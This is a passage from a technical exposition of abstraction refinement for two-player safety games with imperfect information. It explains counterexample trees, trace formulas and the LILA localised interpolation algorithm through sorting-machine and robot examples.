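The extra predicates are observable because a controller's action changes only its own outputs and the turn, and whether it can take the action depends only on variables it can see. The splitting also stops after one step, because controller states connect only to environment states, which keep the original set P. If the extra predicates applied to environment states too, they might require further predicates in the preceding states, and so on.

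Another remedy from the literature on abstraction, the hyper-transition, lets a single move lead to a set of abstract states. Dimitrova rejects it because the number of transitions can then be exponential in the number of abstract states. Her extra predicates guarantee that a larger P gives an abstraction at least as precise as a smaller one. They also ensure that the abstract game has no dead ends if the original has none, and they reduce the computation needed to test for controller moves. If one original state in a refined state has a move into a given group of successors that look alike, all the original states in that refined state do, so the solver only has to find one such move.

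Hidden predicates do not cause the same problem. If the input in the example were hidden, "input = output" would be hidden too. The controller could not distinguish the valuations where it is true after the move from those where it is false, so both would belong to the same successor B, and the program would keep the move. The program must therefore form the sets of valuations before it computes the controller's moves. If it computed moves for single valuations first, no single valuation would be certain to follow, and it would delete a move that the controller has.

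### Why a win in the abstract game is a win in the original

If the controller wins the abstract game, it has an observation-based winning strategy in the original game. Dimitrova and Finkbeiner state this soundness theorem in their 2008 paper, and Dimitrova proves it in her thesis.

The proof compares the abstract game with the game of knowledge sets, which the program never needs to build. It first shows that the real knowledge set always lies inside the set of states that the current abstract state represents. This holds at the start because initial states with the same observation also agree on all observable predicates. Suppose it holds for an abstract state A. Then every original state that can come next has a valuation that can follow A. States with the same observation agree on the observable predicates, so their valuations all belong to the same part B. The extra predicates ensure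 that A has a move to B when it is the controller's turn.

Suppose that a winning strategy in the abstract game moves from A to B. From each original state A represents, some action leads into B. The same actions are available after histories that look alike, and the same action has results that look alike. An action that leads into B after one of these histories therefore leads into B after all of them, because B contains every valuation that looks the same and can follow A. The controller can choose one such action for the whole class of histories, which makes its strategy observation-based.

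Every play under this strategy corresponds to a play of the abstract game that the controller wins. That abstract play contains no error state, and original error states lie only in abstract error states, so the original play is safe. This argument requires the steps of the two games to match one by one, so the method assumes that the controller makes an observation at every step.

The converse of the theorem fails, as it does with perfect information, but here the abstraction may have removed both moves and knowledge that the controller needs.

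### Turning the abstract strategy into a program

If the controller can win the abstract game, it can do so with a memoryless strategy. In the original game, this strategy becomes a finite machine whose state is the current abstract state. At each step, the machine evaluates the observable predicates on the observable variables. Their truth values and the previous abstract state determine the new abstract state. If it is the controller's turn, the machine then outputs an action the strategy prescribes for that state.

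An abstract move may cover several original actions, some of which may be unavailable in some states. In that case, Dimitrova adds conditions on the visible variables. Exactly one condition must hold at a time, and it selects one available action. The machine also has a start state and another state for observations that cannot occur during correct operation, so that its rules are complete.

The observable predicates thus become the conditions in the controller's if-statements. The controller does not have to store exact readings from a sensor with infinitely many possible values or compute the original knowledge sets. Therefore, no finite set of predicates lets the method find a strategy for a game that the controller can win only with infinite memory.

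### The environment wins the first abstract sorting game

In Dimitrova's model of the sorting machine, a visible variable called loc records the stage of the round. The machine waits at 0, an item has arrived at 1, and the first sensor reports its size at 2. The weight reading appears at 3, where the controller chooses a box, and location 4 is the error. Her example begins with eight predicates:

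- the environment is to move
- box = 0
- loc = 0
- loc = 1
- loc = 2
- loc = 4
- loc ≤ 1
- loc ≥ 3

None of the eight predicates mentions type, weight, size or the weight reading. All eight are observable, so the controller can tell any two valuations apart, and every abstract state contains exactly one valuation. Eight truth values have 256 combinations, but only 20 are consistent with two players, two boxes and five locations, and only 12 of these can occur in play. The procedure for extra predicates adds nothing here, because the box number is the only output, and replacing it by 0 or 1 in "box = 0" gives a statement that is always true or always false.

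When the controller has to choose a box, the abstract state records only the turn, the location and the previously chosen box. This merges the five knowledge sets that the real controller can have at this point into one abstract state, which covers items of both types and all weights, after either size report. It also includes an item of type 0 that weighs 10, which the machine never produces.

The controller can choose either box, since both actions are available for every item. After either choice, the environment may move to the error if at least one original state has such a move. The item of type 1 that weighs 4 provides this move after box 0, and the item of type 0 that weighs 3 provides it after box 1. The backward marking procedure therefore marks the states after both choices, then the controller state, then the three earlier stages back to the start, so the environment wins.

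The environment's winning strategy is a tree with eight nodes. The first four form a path from the waiting machine to the controller's decision. The tree then splits into two branches, each with one node for the chosen box and one for the error. The two errors depend on different items, so a separate check is needed to determine whether the tree matches a counterexample in the original game.

Suppose we add the predicate "type = 0", the distinction that let the controller win when it could see every variable. The type is hidden, so the predicate is hidden too. After an item arrives, the abstract state contains two valuations, one for each type. Both remain after the size report and the weight reading because no observable predicate separates them. Whichever box the controller chooses, one valuation allows the environment to move to the error, so the environment still wins. If "type = 0" had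 counted as observable, the program would have reported a win for the controller with a strategy that reads the type of each item.

### The cost depends on the hidden predicates

Each hidden predicate can double the number of valuations that look alike, and the number of their subsets grows exponentially in turn. If k predicates are observable and h are hidden, the number of abstract states is at most

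2ᵏ × (2^(2ʰ) − 1)

For controller states, k includes the extra predicates. The second factor grows as in the subset construction, but with the number of hidden predicates instead of hidden Boolean variables. A hidden variable that no predicate mentions does not increase this factor, even if it has infinitely many values.

Contradictory predicates reduce the numbers further. The robot's four hidden predicates have 16 combinations of truth values, but y cannot be both at least 4 and at most −4, so 12 remain. These 12 combinations have 4,095 nonempty subsets. The seven observable predicates allow 32 combinations (2 players × 4 directions × 4 ranges of x). The abstract game therefore has at most 131,040 states, although the original robot can be in infinitely many positions.

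The method saves work only when a few hidden predicates are enough to decide the game. If refinement needs a predicate for every hidden Boolean variable, the number of possible sets is again as large as in the subset construction. The exponential lower bound still applies in the worst case.

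## Telling a false loss from a real lack of information

When the environment wins the abstract game, the program has a finite tree of abstract states in which every choice of the controller leads to an error. The abstract game favors the environment, so the environment may be unable to force these errors in the original game. Dimitrova and Finkbeiner turn the tree into a logical formula that has a solution exactly when the environment can force errors in the original game as the tree describes. If the formula has no solution, parts of it show whether the abstract moves were too coarse or the abstract controller saw too little.

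### Counterexamples made of knowledge sets

If the controller sees the full state, a counterexample is a tree whose nodes are single states. An environment state has one branch, for the move the environment makes there, and a controller state has one branch for each available action. Every path is finite and ends in an error, so the tree is a winning strategy for the environment.

A controller with imperfect information can lose even when no such tree exists. This happens in the robot game with y hidden, where no single starting value defeats every plan. Evidence that the controller loses has to combine several starting values, although each play has only one.

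Dimitrova therefore puts a nonempty set of states at each node of the tree, under these conditions:

- The root contains initial states that look alike.
- A node where the environment moves has one child. It contains states that the environment can move to, all with the same observation.
- A node where the controller moves has one child for each available action. It contains states that the action can lead to.
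- Every path is finite, and its last node contains at least one error state.

A node need not list every state possible at that point. Leaving states out only makes an error harder to reach, so a tree that meets the conditions with smaller sets is still good evidence.

In the robot game, the root contains both y = 0 and y = 1. The branch for east, east, east ends in a set where the robot that started at y = 0 has hit the wall and the one that started at y = 1 has passed through. The branch for north, east, east, east ends with these outcomes reversed. Both branches fail, because one failure in the last set is enough to make a branch fail.

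Such a tree rules out a winning controller because the actions chosen by any observation-based strategy lead along a single path to a last node that contains an error state. This state has a predecessor in the node before it, and so on back to an initial state, which gives a real history that ends in an error. All histories that run through these nodes look the same to the controller, so this history agrees with the strategy at every step and the strategy loses. The history depends on the strategy, and a different strategy may fail from a different initial state, so the tree can exist even when the environment has no winning strategy of its own.

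### Why the program cannot check one error path at a time

An abstract counterexample tree is genuine if some tree of knowledge sets in the original game follows it. To follow it, each path in the knowledge-set tree must have a matching path of the same length in the abstract tree. Along these paths, each knowledge set must lie within the set of states that the matching abstract state represents, and the matching abstract move must cover each action.

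Under imperfect information, the tree may be spurious even if every one of its paths exists in the original game. This happens when the paths require different observations before the controller has chosen between them, so the controller can tell them apart and choose its action accordingly.

A variant of the robot game in Dimitrova's thesis shows how this happens. It adds a visible variable that equals y at the start and is 0 afterwards. Going north three times leads to an error if y starts at 1, because the robot reaches the outer wall at y = 4. Going east three times leads to an error if y starts at 0. But the controller can read the starting value before its first move, so it can safely go north three times if the value is 0 and east three times if it is 1. A tree that relies on both errors is therefore spurious. In the original game, y is hidden throughout, so the two starts look alike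 and the same two error paths are compatible.

The program has to check all the controller's choices together, because comparing error paths only in pairs can make a false loss look real. For example, a machine might sort three types of item into three boxes, one for each type, with a sensor that reports the type correctly. Boxes 1 and 2 are both wrong for an item of type 3, so error paths for these two choices can share an observation. The same holds for every other pair of boxes. But for every observation, one box is right, so the controller wins.

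### One formula for each sequence of actions

Dimitrova and Finkbeiner's test works as follows.

1. List every sequence of actions that the controller can take on its way through the abstract tree. They call such a sequence a trace.
2. For each trace, write a formula whose solutions are the real error paths for these actions that stay within the abstract tree.
3. Rename the variables so that two trace formulas share their visible variables for as long as the actions in the two traces agree. Give each formula its own hidden variables throughout.
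4. Join all the trace formulas with "and".

The traces contain only the controller's actions, because the tree already fixes what the environment does at the abstract level. If an abstract move covers several original actions, each starts a separate trace, because the environment may need a different hidden state to defeat each one.

A trace formula has a separate copy of the game's variables for every step. Suppose the abstract tree contains a path A₀A₁…Aₘ for the actions in trace τ. The formula for this path requires that

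- v₀ is an initial state
- each vᵢ is one of the original states that Aᵢ represents
- the rules allow each move from vᵢ to vᵢ₊₁, and the controller's moves use the actions in τ
- vₘ is an error state

If several paths in the abstract tree fit the same actions, the trace formula joins their formulas with "or", since one real error path is enough.

The renaming in step 3 accounts for imperfect information. Suppose two traces both begin with east and then differ. Until the controller makes its second choice, it must see the same observations on both error paths, though the hidden parts of the states may differ from the first state onward. After the second choice, the observations may differ too, because the controller has taken a different action on each path and remembers which one it took.

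Different rules for sharing variables would test for different things:

| Variables shared while the actions agree | What a solution provides |
|---|---|
| None | a separate error path for each trace |
| Visible only | a counterexample tree over knowledge sets |
| Visible and hidden | a tree of single states, which defeats even a controller that sees everything |

If the traces shared no variables, the program would accept the spurious tree for the robot that can read its starting position. If the traces also shared the hidden variables, the program would reject the real counterexample for the robot that cannot see y, because no single value of y defeats every plan.

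### The formula is satisfiable exactly when the tree is genuine

Dimitrova and Finkbeiner state this equivalence as a theorem in their 2008 paper, and Dimitrova proves it in her thesis. Both directions of the proof convert between error paths and knowledge sets.

Suppose first that the formula has a solution. The solution contains a real error path for every trace, and any two of these paths show the same observations while their actions agree. We build a tree of knowledge sets from these paths. The root contains all initial states with the first observation in the solution. At each later step, we collect all the states that the action or the environment's move can lead to and keep those with the solution's observation at that point. Each set then contains the corresponding states of all the error paths that pass through it, so no set is empty and every branch reaches a set with an error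 state, where we end it. The result is a counterexample tree in the original game that follows the abstract one.

Conversely, suppose that a tree of knowledge sets follows the abstract tree. For each trace, we choose an error state in the last node of its branch and work back through predecessors to an initial state, which gives a real error path. Two traces that begin with the same actions pass through the same nodes at the start. All states in a node have the same visible values, so the two error paths agree on the visible variables there, though perhaps not on the hidden ones. The values along the error paths therefore satisfy every trace formula and agree on the variables these formulas share, so they satisfy the whole formula.

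The theorem reduces a question about strategies to a search for values of variables. The formula contains no "for all", because the program writes out each of the controller's choices as a separate trace. If the rules of the game use linear arithmetic, existing solvers can decide the formula even when the original game has infinitely many states.

This works only if the controller has finitely many actions. A controller that chooses how long to wait before it acts may have infinitely many, and the conjunction would then be infinite. For timed games of this kind, Dimitrova uses formulas that alternate "for all" and "there exists", and a refinement procedure with an extra stage.

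### Three possible results

After the solver has examined the whole formula and its parts, the program can distinguish three cases:

- The whole formula has a solution. The tree is genuine, and the controller loses the original game.
- Some trace formula has no solution even on its own. The environment cannot defeat that sequence of actions in the way the tree describes, so the abstract moves are too coarse.
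- Each trace formula has a solution, but the whole formula has none. Every error in the tree can happen, but not after observations that agree as the tree requires. The abstract controller sees too little.

The robot game gives an example of moves that are too coarse. In one of its early abstract games, Dimitrova finds a counterexample tree with two controller decisions on each path. With four directions to choose from, the tree has 4² = 16 traces. The formula for the trace where the robot chooses north twice has no solution. The robot starts with y at most 1, so after two completed moves north y is at most 3, and the outer wall is at 4. The robot has also used only two of its four moves. But the abstract game records only whether y ≥ 4 and whether the robot has taken more than three steps, so the environment can switch these from "not yet" to "yes" at any time. The tree is spurious because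 this trace is impossible, even if the other 15 formulas have solutions.

The abstract moves can also be too coarse because the controller lacks a move it has in the original game. The test covers this case by counting it as a loss when the controller cannot act. If the abstract tree ends at a controller state with no moves, each original action forms a trace there, and a real state in which that action is unavailable can also satisfy the trace's formula. If the action is always available and no error has occurred, the formula has no solution.

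If a tree has both an impossible trace and a conflict between its other traces, Dimitrova's program deals with the impossible trace first. The two faults need different new predicates because the moves may depend on hidden conditions, but only conditions on visible variables can let the controller observe more.

A genuine tree settles the original game, but a spurious tree does not show that the controller wins, because the environment may have another tree that works.

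### The sorting machine sees too little in the abstract game

The eight-node counterexample tree in the first abstract sorting game has only one controller decision, so there are two traces, "box 0" and "box 1". Each error path has six states, and the controller chooses a box in the fourth.

The two paths share the visible variables in the first four states. Write s for the shared size report and r for the shared weight reading. Each path has its own item, with type t₀ and weight w₀ on the path for box 0, and t₁ and w₁ on the path for box 1. Without the parts that only keep track of turns and locations, the two trace formulas are:

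- Box 0: t₀ = 1, w₀ is between 4 and 10, and the sensors give s and r for this item.
- Box 1: t₁ = 0, w₁ is between 1 and 5, and the sensors give s and r for this item.

Each formula has solutions on its own, because box 0 is wrong for all seven type 1 items and box 1 is wrong for all five type 0 items. Checking the paths one at a time would therefore find nothing wrong with the tree.

The formulas contradict each other. An item of type 1 weighs at least 4, so r is middle or high. An item of type 0 weighs at most 5, so r is low or middle. The two paths share r, so r must be middle. The item of type 1 therefore weighs 4 or 5, and the first sensor reports size 1. The item of type 0 weighs 3, 4 or 5, and the first sensor reports size 2. But the paths also share s, the size that the first sensor reports, so no solution exists.

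Pairing each of the seven type 1 items with each of the five type 0 items gives 35 pairs. The two items have the same weight reading in six pairs and the same size report in 17, but no pair matches on both. The tree is spurious because the abstract controller, unlike the real one, sees neither the weight reading nor the size report.

The contradiction depends on the size report, which has disappeared by the time the controller chooses a box. If the program required the two paths to agree only on what the controller sees at that moment, it would accept an item of type 1 that weighs 4 and an item of type 0 that weighs 3, since both give a middle reading. It would then report a real loss, although a controller with one bit of memory wins. The formula takes memory into account by making the two paths share the visible variables at every earlier step.

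The information may even lie in the relation between two observations, as in the earlier example where the controller has to output h and the visible number x changes sign only if h = 1. An error after output 0 requires h = 1, so two successive readings have opposite signs, while an error after output 1 requires h = 0, so they have the same sign. No pair of readings is compatible with both values of h, although either reading alone is.

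### Without the size sensor, the loss is real

Now suppose the machine passes through the same stages but has no sensor to report the size. The first abstract game is unchanged because none of its predicates involve the size. The environment wins with the same eight-node tree, and the program produces the same two trace formulas without s and the conditions on it.

The whole formula now has a solution. An item of type 1 that weighs 4 defeats box 0, an item of type 0 that weighs 4 defeats box 1, and both give a middle reading. Any of the six pairs that agree on the reading would do. The theorem therefore turns the abstract tree into a counterexample in the original game:

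1. The machine waits.
2. An item arrives, and the knowledge set contains all twelve possible items.
3. The machine passes the first sensor's old position, and the knowledge set stays the same.
4. The reading is middle, which leaves {(0, 3), (0, 4), (0, 5), (1, 4), (1, 5)}.
5. If the controller chooses box 0, the next set contains the error because the item may be of type 1. If it chooses box 1, the next set contains the error because the item may be of type 0.

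The program can stop here without refining the abstract game, because more predicates would not change the result. The eight predicates are enough to prove the loss, since the solver checks the tree against the full rules of the original game.

Even an exact scale would not let the controller win, because both types occur at weights 4 and 5. Requiring the two paths to have the same weight would reduce the pairs that satisfy the formula from six to two, but one such pair is enough for a real loss. The controller needs information other than the weight, such as the size report we removed.

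In this machine, the loss comes entirely from missing information, since a controller that saw the type would always choose the right box. But the formula would also be satisfiable if the environment could produce an item that fits neither box, and then no sensor could help, so satisfiability alone does not show that missing information caused the loss. We can distinguish the two cases for a given tree by making the traces share the hidden variables as well. In the sorting machine, the formula then has no solution, because a single item would have to be of type 1 on one path and of type 0 on the other. If the formula still had a solution with all variables shared, the controller would lose however much it could see.

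### How large the formula becomes

The formula for the sorting machine is small, with 64 variables. Each state has seven variables, five visible (turn, location, box, size report and weight reading) and two hidden (type and weight). In the first four states, the two paths share 20 visible variables and have 16 hidden ones between them. The two states after the decision on each path add 28 more. If the paths shared no variables, the formula would have 84.

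The size grows quickly with the number of decisions. If the controller has a actions and makes d decisions on every path, there are aᵈ traces. Suppose that the tree starts with a decision, that one environment move follows each action, and that only one abstract path fits each trace. The formula then contains (2d + 1)aᵈ copies of the hidden variables, one for each state on each path. It has fewer copies of the visible variables, because traces share them while their actions agree. There are 1 + 2(a + a² + … + aᵈ) of these. For four actions, as in the robot game, the numbers are:

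| Decisions on each path | Traces | Copies of the visible variables | Copies of the hidden variables |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 12 |
| 2 | 16 | 41 | 80 |
| 4 | 256 | 681 | 2,304 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 2,796,201 | 22,020,096 |

Abstraction does not reduce the number of traces in a tree of a given depth, because the program counts original actions. In a version of the robot game with very few predicates, all four directions form a single abstract move, but each direction still needs its own error path. A branch adds few traces if the environment can force an error on it early.

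The environment can win the abstract game with a memoryless strategy, and no path of the resulting tree visits the same abstract state twice, because the controller could otherwise repeat its actions between the two visits forever and avoid the error. A path therefore contains at most c decisions, where c is the number of controller states in the abstract game. This still allows about aᶜ traces in the worst case, and c can grow with every new predicate.

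Some small games need enormous counterexample trees. In the counter made from hidden loops of 2, 3 and 5 states, which has ten states in total, the controller has no safe answer left at the thirtieth increase. It has three safe answers at 8 of the first 29 increases, two at 14 and one at the other 7. Every sequence of safe answers needs its own branch, which gives 3⁸ × 2¹⁴ = 107,495,424 branches. Each branch splits into three at the thirtieth increase, so a counterexample tree has at least 322,486,272 traces.

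Most of this work is repetition, because the tree formula treats each sequence of safe loops separately. The controller has the same knowledge set whichever safe loop it chooses, so the game of knowledge sets can treat all these sequences as one. To confirm a real loss, the solver has to find compatible error paths for all the traces at once. Rejecting a spurious tree can take much less work, since one impossible trace or a small group of conflicting traces is enough.

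## Choosing new predicates for each kind of false loss

After the solver rejects a counterexample tree, the program has to add predicates that stop the environment from winning in the same way again. Most predicates would only enlarge the abstract game without removing the tree, so Dimitrova and Finkbeiner compute the new ones from the contradiction the solver found. They refine the abstract moves if some trace is impossible, and the abstract controller's observations if each trace is possible alone but not together with the others.

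### Refining the moves by working backwards

Suppose that a trace has no real error path. The program follows the trace through the abstract tree from the end to the root. For each node, it computes the condition under which an error can still happen:

- At the last node, the state must be an error state.
- Where the environment moves, the state must have a move to a state that meets the next node's condition.
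- Where the controller moves, the trace's action must lead to a state that meets the next node's condition, or be unavailable.

At each node, the program considers only states that the abstract state represents. No initial state meets the condition at the root, because such a state would start a real error path.

The program then adds all the predicates in these conditions to the abstract game, so two states with the same truth values either both meet a condition or both fail it. The abstract play starts with valuations that fail the condition at the root, and a state that fails one condition cannot move to a state that meets the next. The trace therefore cannot end in an error state, and the environment can no longer use this tree.

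The program also adds a predicate for each action in the trace, such as "move = north", so that the abstract game does not merge that action with others.

Dimitrova applies this repair to the robot game, where the trace "north, north" is impossible. At the end of the trace, an error requires y ≥ 4, or more than three steps while x is still below 6. The controller's second choice of north changes neither y nor the number of steps. The environment's preceding move adds 1 to both, so before that move the robot must have y ≥ 3 or steps > 2. With the predicates "steps > 2" and "y ≥ 3", the abstract game records that both are false at the start, so the environment can no longer move directly to an error.

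The complete backward calculation can also produce predicates that are not needed for the contradiction. One of the robot's errors is y ≤ −4, and a robot that moves north reaches this error only from y ≤ −5. The abstract state already excludes such values, but a program that collects every predicate would still add "y ≤ −5".

Interpolation avoids some of this excess. The program cuts the error path at one state and writes one formula for how the play reaches that state and another for how an error follows. Since the two formulas contradict each other and share only that state's variables, an interpolant is a condition on that state. Dimitrova obtains "steps > 2" and "y ≥ 3" this way. This is the usual method in program verification, and it works here because an impossible trace involves only one path at a time.

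Each repair of this kind goes only as far back as the tree requires. If the environment next wins with a tree that is one robot move longer, the program may need "steps > 1" and "y ≥ 2". The resulting pattern appears in a later abstract game in the thesis, whose 26 predicates include thresholds of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the number of steps, and "x < 6", "x < 4", "x < 2" and "x < 0", whose thresholds are one move east apart.

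### Refining the observations

When every trace has a real error path, the backward conditions contain no contradiction to remove. The program instead needs a condition on the visible variables that separates the error paths of different traces. An interpolant provides one. For two contradictory formulas φ and ψ, it is a formula θ such that

- φ implies θ
- θ contradicts ψ
- θ mentions only variables that occur in both φ and ψ.

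The program gave each trace formula its own hidden variables, so two trace formulas share only visible ones. Their interpolant therefore contains no variables hidden from the controller.

In the robot variant where the controller can read the starting value of y, Dimitrova's interpolant gives the predicate "reading ≤ 0". The abstract controller can use this predicate to choose, before its first move, whether to go north three times or east three times.

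A contradiction may involve more than two traces, so the procedure has a loop:

1. Find a minimal contradictory set of trace formulas, one that becomes satisfiable if any formula is left out.
2. Add predicates for the actions in these traces.
3. Take one formula φ out of the set and join the others with "and" to form ψ.
4. Compute an interpolant θ for φ and ψ, and add its predicates.
5. Add θ to each of the other formulas, and repeat from step 3 until only one formula is left.

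The machine with three types of item and three boxes shows why one interpolant may not be enough. The formula for box 1 allows the sensor's reading r to be 2 or 3, the one for box 2 allows 1 or 3, and the one for box 3 allows 1 or 2, so any two of the formulas are consistent but all three together are contradictory.

Suppose the program removes the formula for box 1. The other two together require r = 1, so r ≥ 2 is an interpolant. If the program stopped here, the abstract controller could recognise type 1 but not distinguish types 2 and 3. Step 5 adds r ≥ 2 to the formulas for boxes 2 and 3, which then require r = 3 and r = 2 respectively. These contradict each other, and the next interpolant is r ≥ 3. The two predicates together identify all three types.

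### Why each predicate must refer to one moment

An interpolant for two trace formulas contains only visible variables, but those variables may come from different steps of the play. For example, if x₀ and x₁ are successive values of a visible variable x, the condition x₀ + x₁ ≤ 5 may separate the error paths, but the abstract game can't use it because the game evaluates predicates on one state at a time.

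This difficulty does not arise when the program cuts a single path, because the two halves share only one state, whereas two traces can share the visible variables of several states. Dimitrova and Finkbeiner point out that existing interpolation methods could guarantee that predicates are visible or that each concerns a single state, but not both.

They therefore ask for a localised interpolant, in which each atomic condition refers to a single moment, though different conditions may refer to different moments. For example, "x₀ ≤ 2 and x₁ ≤ 3" is localised, and the program can extract the predicates "x ≤ 2" and "x ≤ 3" by dropping the step numbers.

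### How LILA finds them

The LILA algorithm (Linear Interpolation with Localized Atoms) works for linear inequalities over the rational numbers. It extends an earlier method that finds interpolants by linear programming.

Suppose the error paths of one trace require x₀ ≤ 2 and x₁ ≤ 3, while those of another require x₀ + x₁ ≥ 6, or equivalently −x₀ − x₁ ≤ −6. Adding the three inequalities gives 0 ≤ −1, so the conditions contradict each other. *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (2026) explains that we can prove any contradictory set of such inequalities over the reals contradictory by multiplying each one by a non-negative number and adding the results.

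The proof also contains an interpolant. Adding only the inequalities of the first trace gives x₀ + x₁ ≤ 5, which follows from that trace and contradicts the other. Each trace defines a polyhedron, and *A Survey of Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2016) describes the interpolant as a hyperplane that separates the two. Here the separating line is diagonal, so the interpolant involves values from both moments.

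LILA looks for a proof that it can take apart by moments. Let Ax ≤ a be the inequalities of one formula and Bx ≤ b those of the other. Here the vector x contains all the variables from all the steps, and X₀, …, Xₙ are the groups of variables that belong to each step. LILA searches for rows of multipliers λ, μ and λ₀, …, λₙ that satisfy

- λ ≥ 0, μ ≥ 0 and λⱼ ≥ 0 for every j
- λA + μB = 0, so that all variables cancel
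- λa + μb ≤ −1, so that the sum is a contradiction
- λ = λ₀ + … + λₙ
- for every j, λⱼA has coefficient 0 for each variable outside Xⱼ.

The first three lines describe an ordinary proof of contradiction. Any negative total is enough, because we can scale the multipliers until it is at most −1. The last two lines split the contribution of Ax ≤ a into one inequality per moment. A, B, a and b are known, so all the constraints are linear in the multipliers, which a linear programming solver can find.

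In the example,

A = (1 0; 0 1), a = (2, 3), B = (−1 −1), b = −6.

The multipliers λ = (1, 1) and μ = 1 give λA + μB = (1, 1) + (−1, −1) = 0 and λa + μb = 2 + 3 − 6 = −1. LILA splits λ into λ₀ = (1, 0) and λ₁ = (0, 1). Then λ₀A = (1, 0) has a zero coefficient for x₁, and λ₁A = (0, 1) has a zero coefficient for x₀. This gives the interpolant "x₀ ≤ 2 and x₁ ≤ 3".

Each part λⱼAx ≤ λⱼa follows from Ax ≤ a, because it is a non-negative combination of those inequalities. Together, the parts imply their sum, which contradicts Bx ≤ b. The parts also contain only shared variables. If a variable occurs only in A, its coefficient in λA must be 0 because λA + μB = 0. The variable belongs to only one moment, so its coefficient is also 0 in every part. The original inequalities may still contain hidden variables or link several moments, as long as the unwanted terms cancel.

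Strict inequalities need an extra rule. The conditions x ≥ 3 and x < 3 contradict each other, but their sum is 0 < 0, and no multipliers bring the total below zero. LILA therefore also accepts a total of 0 if at least one strict inequality has a positive multiplier.

The result can depend on which formula comes first. If LILA starts from x₀ + x₁ ≥ 6, it has only one inequality to split, and every positive multiple of it contains variables from both moments. LILA then exchanges the two formulas, obtains "x₀ ≤ 2 and x₁ ≤ 3" as before, and negates this to get "x₀ > 2 or x₁ > 3". Exchanging the formulas gives interpolants that join their conditions with "or".

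Real trace formulas contain many alternatives, because the environment often has several moves. The program can write each formula as a list of systems of inequalities, any one of which may hold. It runs LILA on every pair of systems, one from each list, and combines the answers θₖₗ into

(θ₁₁ and θ₁₂ and …) or (θ₂₁ and θ₂₂ and …) or …

In the earlier game where a visible number changes sign exactly when h = 1, the formula for each output has two systems, one for each sign of the first reading. In each of the four pairs, the two systems give opposite signs to exactly one reading, so LILA needs only a condition on that reading. This gives the predicates "x > 0" and "x < 0".

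The number of pairs can be large. If each formula contains ten independent two-way choices, it expands into 1,024 systems, which gives 1,048,576 pairs. Dimitrova's prototype avoids the full expansion by using the solver's proof that the formulas conflict. It runs LILA only on the contradictory groups of inequalities in that proof, then combines the results along the proof's steps.

### When no localised interpolant exists

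Suppose one trace requires x₀ + x₁ ≤ 5 and the other x₀ + x₁ ≥ 6, with no limits on x₀ or x₁. These constraints have an ordinary interpolant but no localised one, because a localised formula can only compare x₀ and x₁ separately with finitely many constants. If x₀ is above all the constants used for x₀, and large enough that 5 − x₀ and 6 − x₀ are both below all the constants used for x₁, then the pairs (x₀, 5 − x₀) and (x₀, 6 − x₀) agree on every comparison. The formula therefore cannot separate them, which an interpolant must do.

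A better algorithm would not help here, because a controller that has to act on the sum must remember the first reading exactly, and a finite controller cannot do this for readings of unlimited size. If both readings lay between 0 and 10, finitely many thresholds would be enough.

LILA can also fail to find a localised interpolant when one exists. Let x₀ lie between 0 and 4. On one error path the reading stays the same, so x₁ = x₀, and on the other it rises by 3, so x₁ = x₀ + 3. A conjunction of localised conditions that covers the first path must allow every x₀ and x₁ between 0 and 4, which includes x₀ = 0, x₁ = 3 from the second path. If the formulas are exchanged, the conjunction must cover the second path, and it then includes x₀ = x₁ = 4 from the first.

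Splitting the constant readings at x₀ = 2 solves it. If x₀ ≤ 2, then x₁ ≤ 2 as well, whereas the other path always has x₁ ≥ 3. If x₀ > 2, the constant reading still has x₁ ≤ 4, whereas the other path has x₁ > 5. Together these give the localised interpolant

x₁ ≤ 2 or (x₀ > 2 and x₁ ≤ 4).

Dimitrova and Finkbeiner prove that LILA finds a localised interpolant whenever there is one that is a conjunction of inequalities, one per moment. For harder cases, Dimitrova describes a version that introduces splits systematically. If it finds no interpolant, it splits one of the systems into the cases x < c, x = c and x > c, where x is a single variable and c is a whole number between −m and m, and tries again. When it runs out of useful splits, it increases m. In the example, m = 4 is enough. The search eventually succeeds if some interpolant uses only comparisons of single variables with whole numbers.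 Otherwise it may increase m forever.

The restriction to rational arithmetic also matters because some formulas conflict only because their variables are whole numbers, and there may be no proof of the conflict by adding inequalities. *A Survey of Satisfiability Modulo Theory* notes that most methods for whole numbers derive new constraints that mix variables from both formulas, which makes it harder to extract an interpolant.

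### Three observable predicates for the sorting machine

The false loss in the first abstract sorting game comes from missing observations, so the program applies LILA to the formulas for "box 0" and "box 1". An error after box 0 requires an item of type 1, which can produce three combinations of size report and weight reading. An error after box 1 requires an item of type 0, which can produce two. This gives six pairs of systems, and a condition that separates each pair:

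| Type 1 produces | Type 0 produces size 1, reading below 3 | Type 0 produces size 2, reading from 3 to below 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Size 1, reading from 3 to below 6 | reading ≥ 3 | size ≤ 1 |
| Size 1, reading 6 or more | reading ≥ 3 | reading ≥ 6 |
| Size 2, reading 6 or more | reading ≥ 3 | reading ≥ 6 |

For the size condition, LILA adds size ≤ 1 from one system to −size ≤ −2 from the other and gets 0 ≤ −1. For the two reading conditions, it uses the rule for strict inequalities, since "reading ≥ 3" and "reading < 3" have no gap between them.

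Joining the conditions in each row with "and" and the rows with "or" gives an interpolant that simplifies to

(size ≤ 1 and reading ≥ 3) or reading ≥ 6.

Dimitrova lists the predicates as "size ≥ 2", "reading < 3" and "reading < 6". They negate the conditions in the table, so they carry the same information. All three are necessary. In the top row, the two systems on the left have the same size and the two on the right have the same range of readings, so each pair differs on only one sensor. In the bottom right cell, both items have size 2, and only a threshold at exactly 6 separates their readings.

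The size predicate belongs to the third state of the error path, and the two reading predicates belong to the fourth, where the controller chooses a box. The machine resets the size to 0 when the weight reading appears, so no single state contains both numbers. LILA therefore has to separate the pair in the bottom left cell with a condition on one number or a separate condition on each, whereas an ordinary interpolation method could use "size + reading ≥ 8".

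### Why these three predicates are not enough

The abstract sorting game now has eleven predicates, including the original eight, and all of them are observable. Each abstract state still contains exactly one valuation. After the size report, the abstract game records whether "size ≥ 2" is true. One step later the size is 0, so the predicate is false whatever the report was, and the abstract state no longer contains the earlier report.

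The weight reading does not help the abstract controller either. No predicate connects the reading with the weight or the type, so the environment can show a low reading and then treat the item as type 1. Both boxes still lead to the error, whichever size report and whichever of the three bands the environment chooses.

The interpolant shows that the observations distinguish the two errors, but the abstract game must also represent what an observation implies. A size report of 1 followed by a middle reading rules out type 0 because of how size, weight and type are related. To use this relation, the abstract game must track the hidden type and weight, which requires hidden predicates, and observation refinement never produces these.

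### The follow-up step

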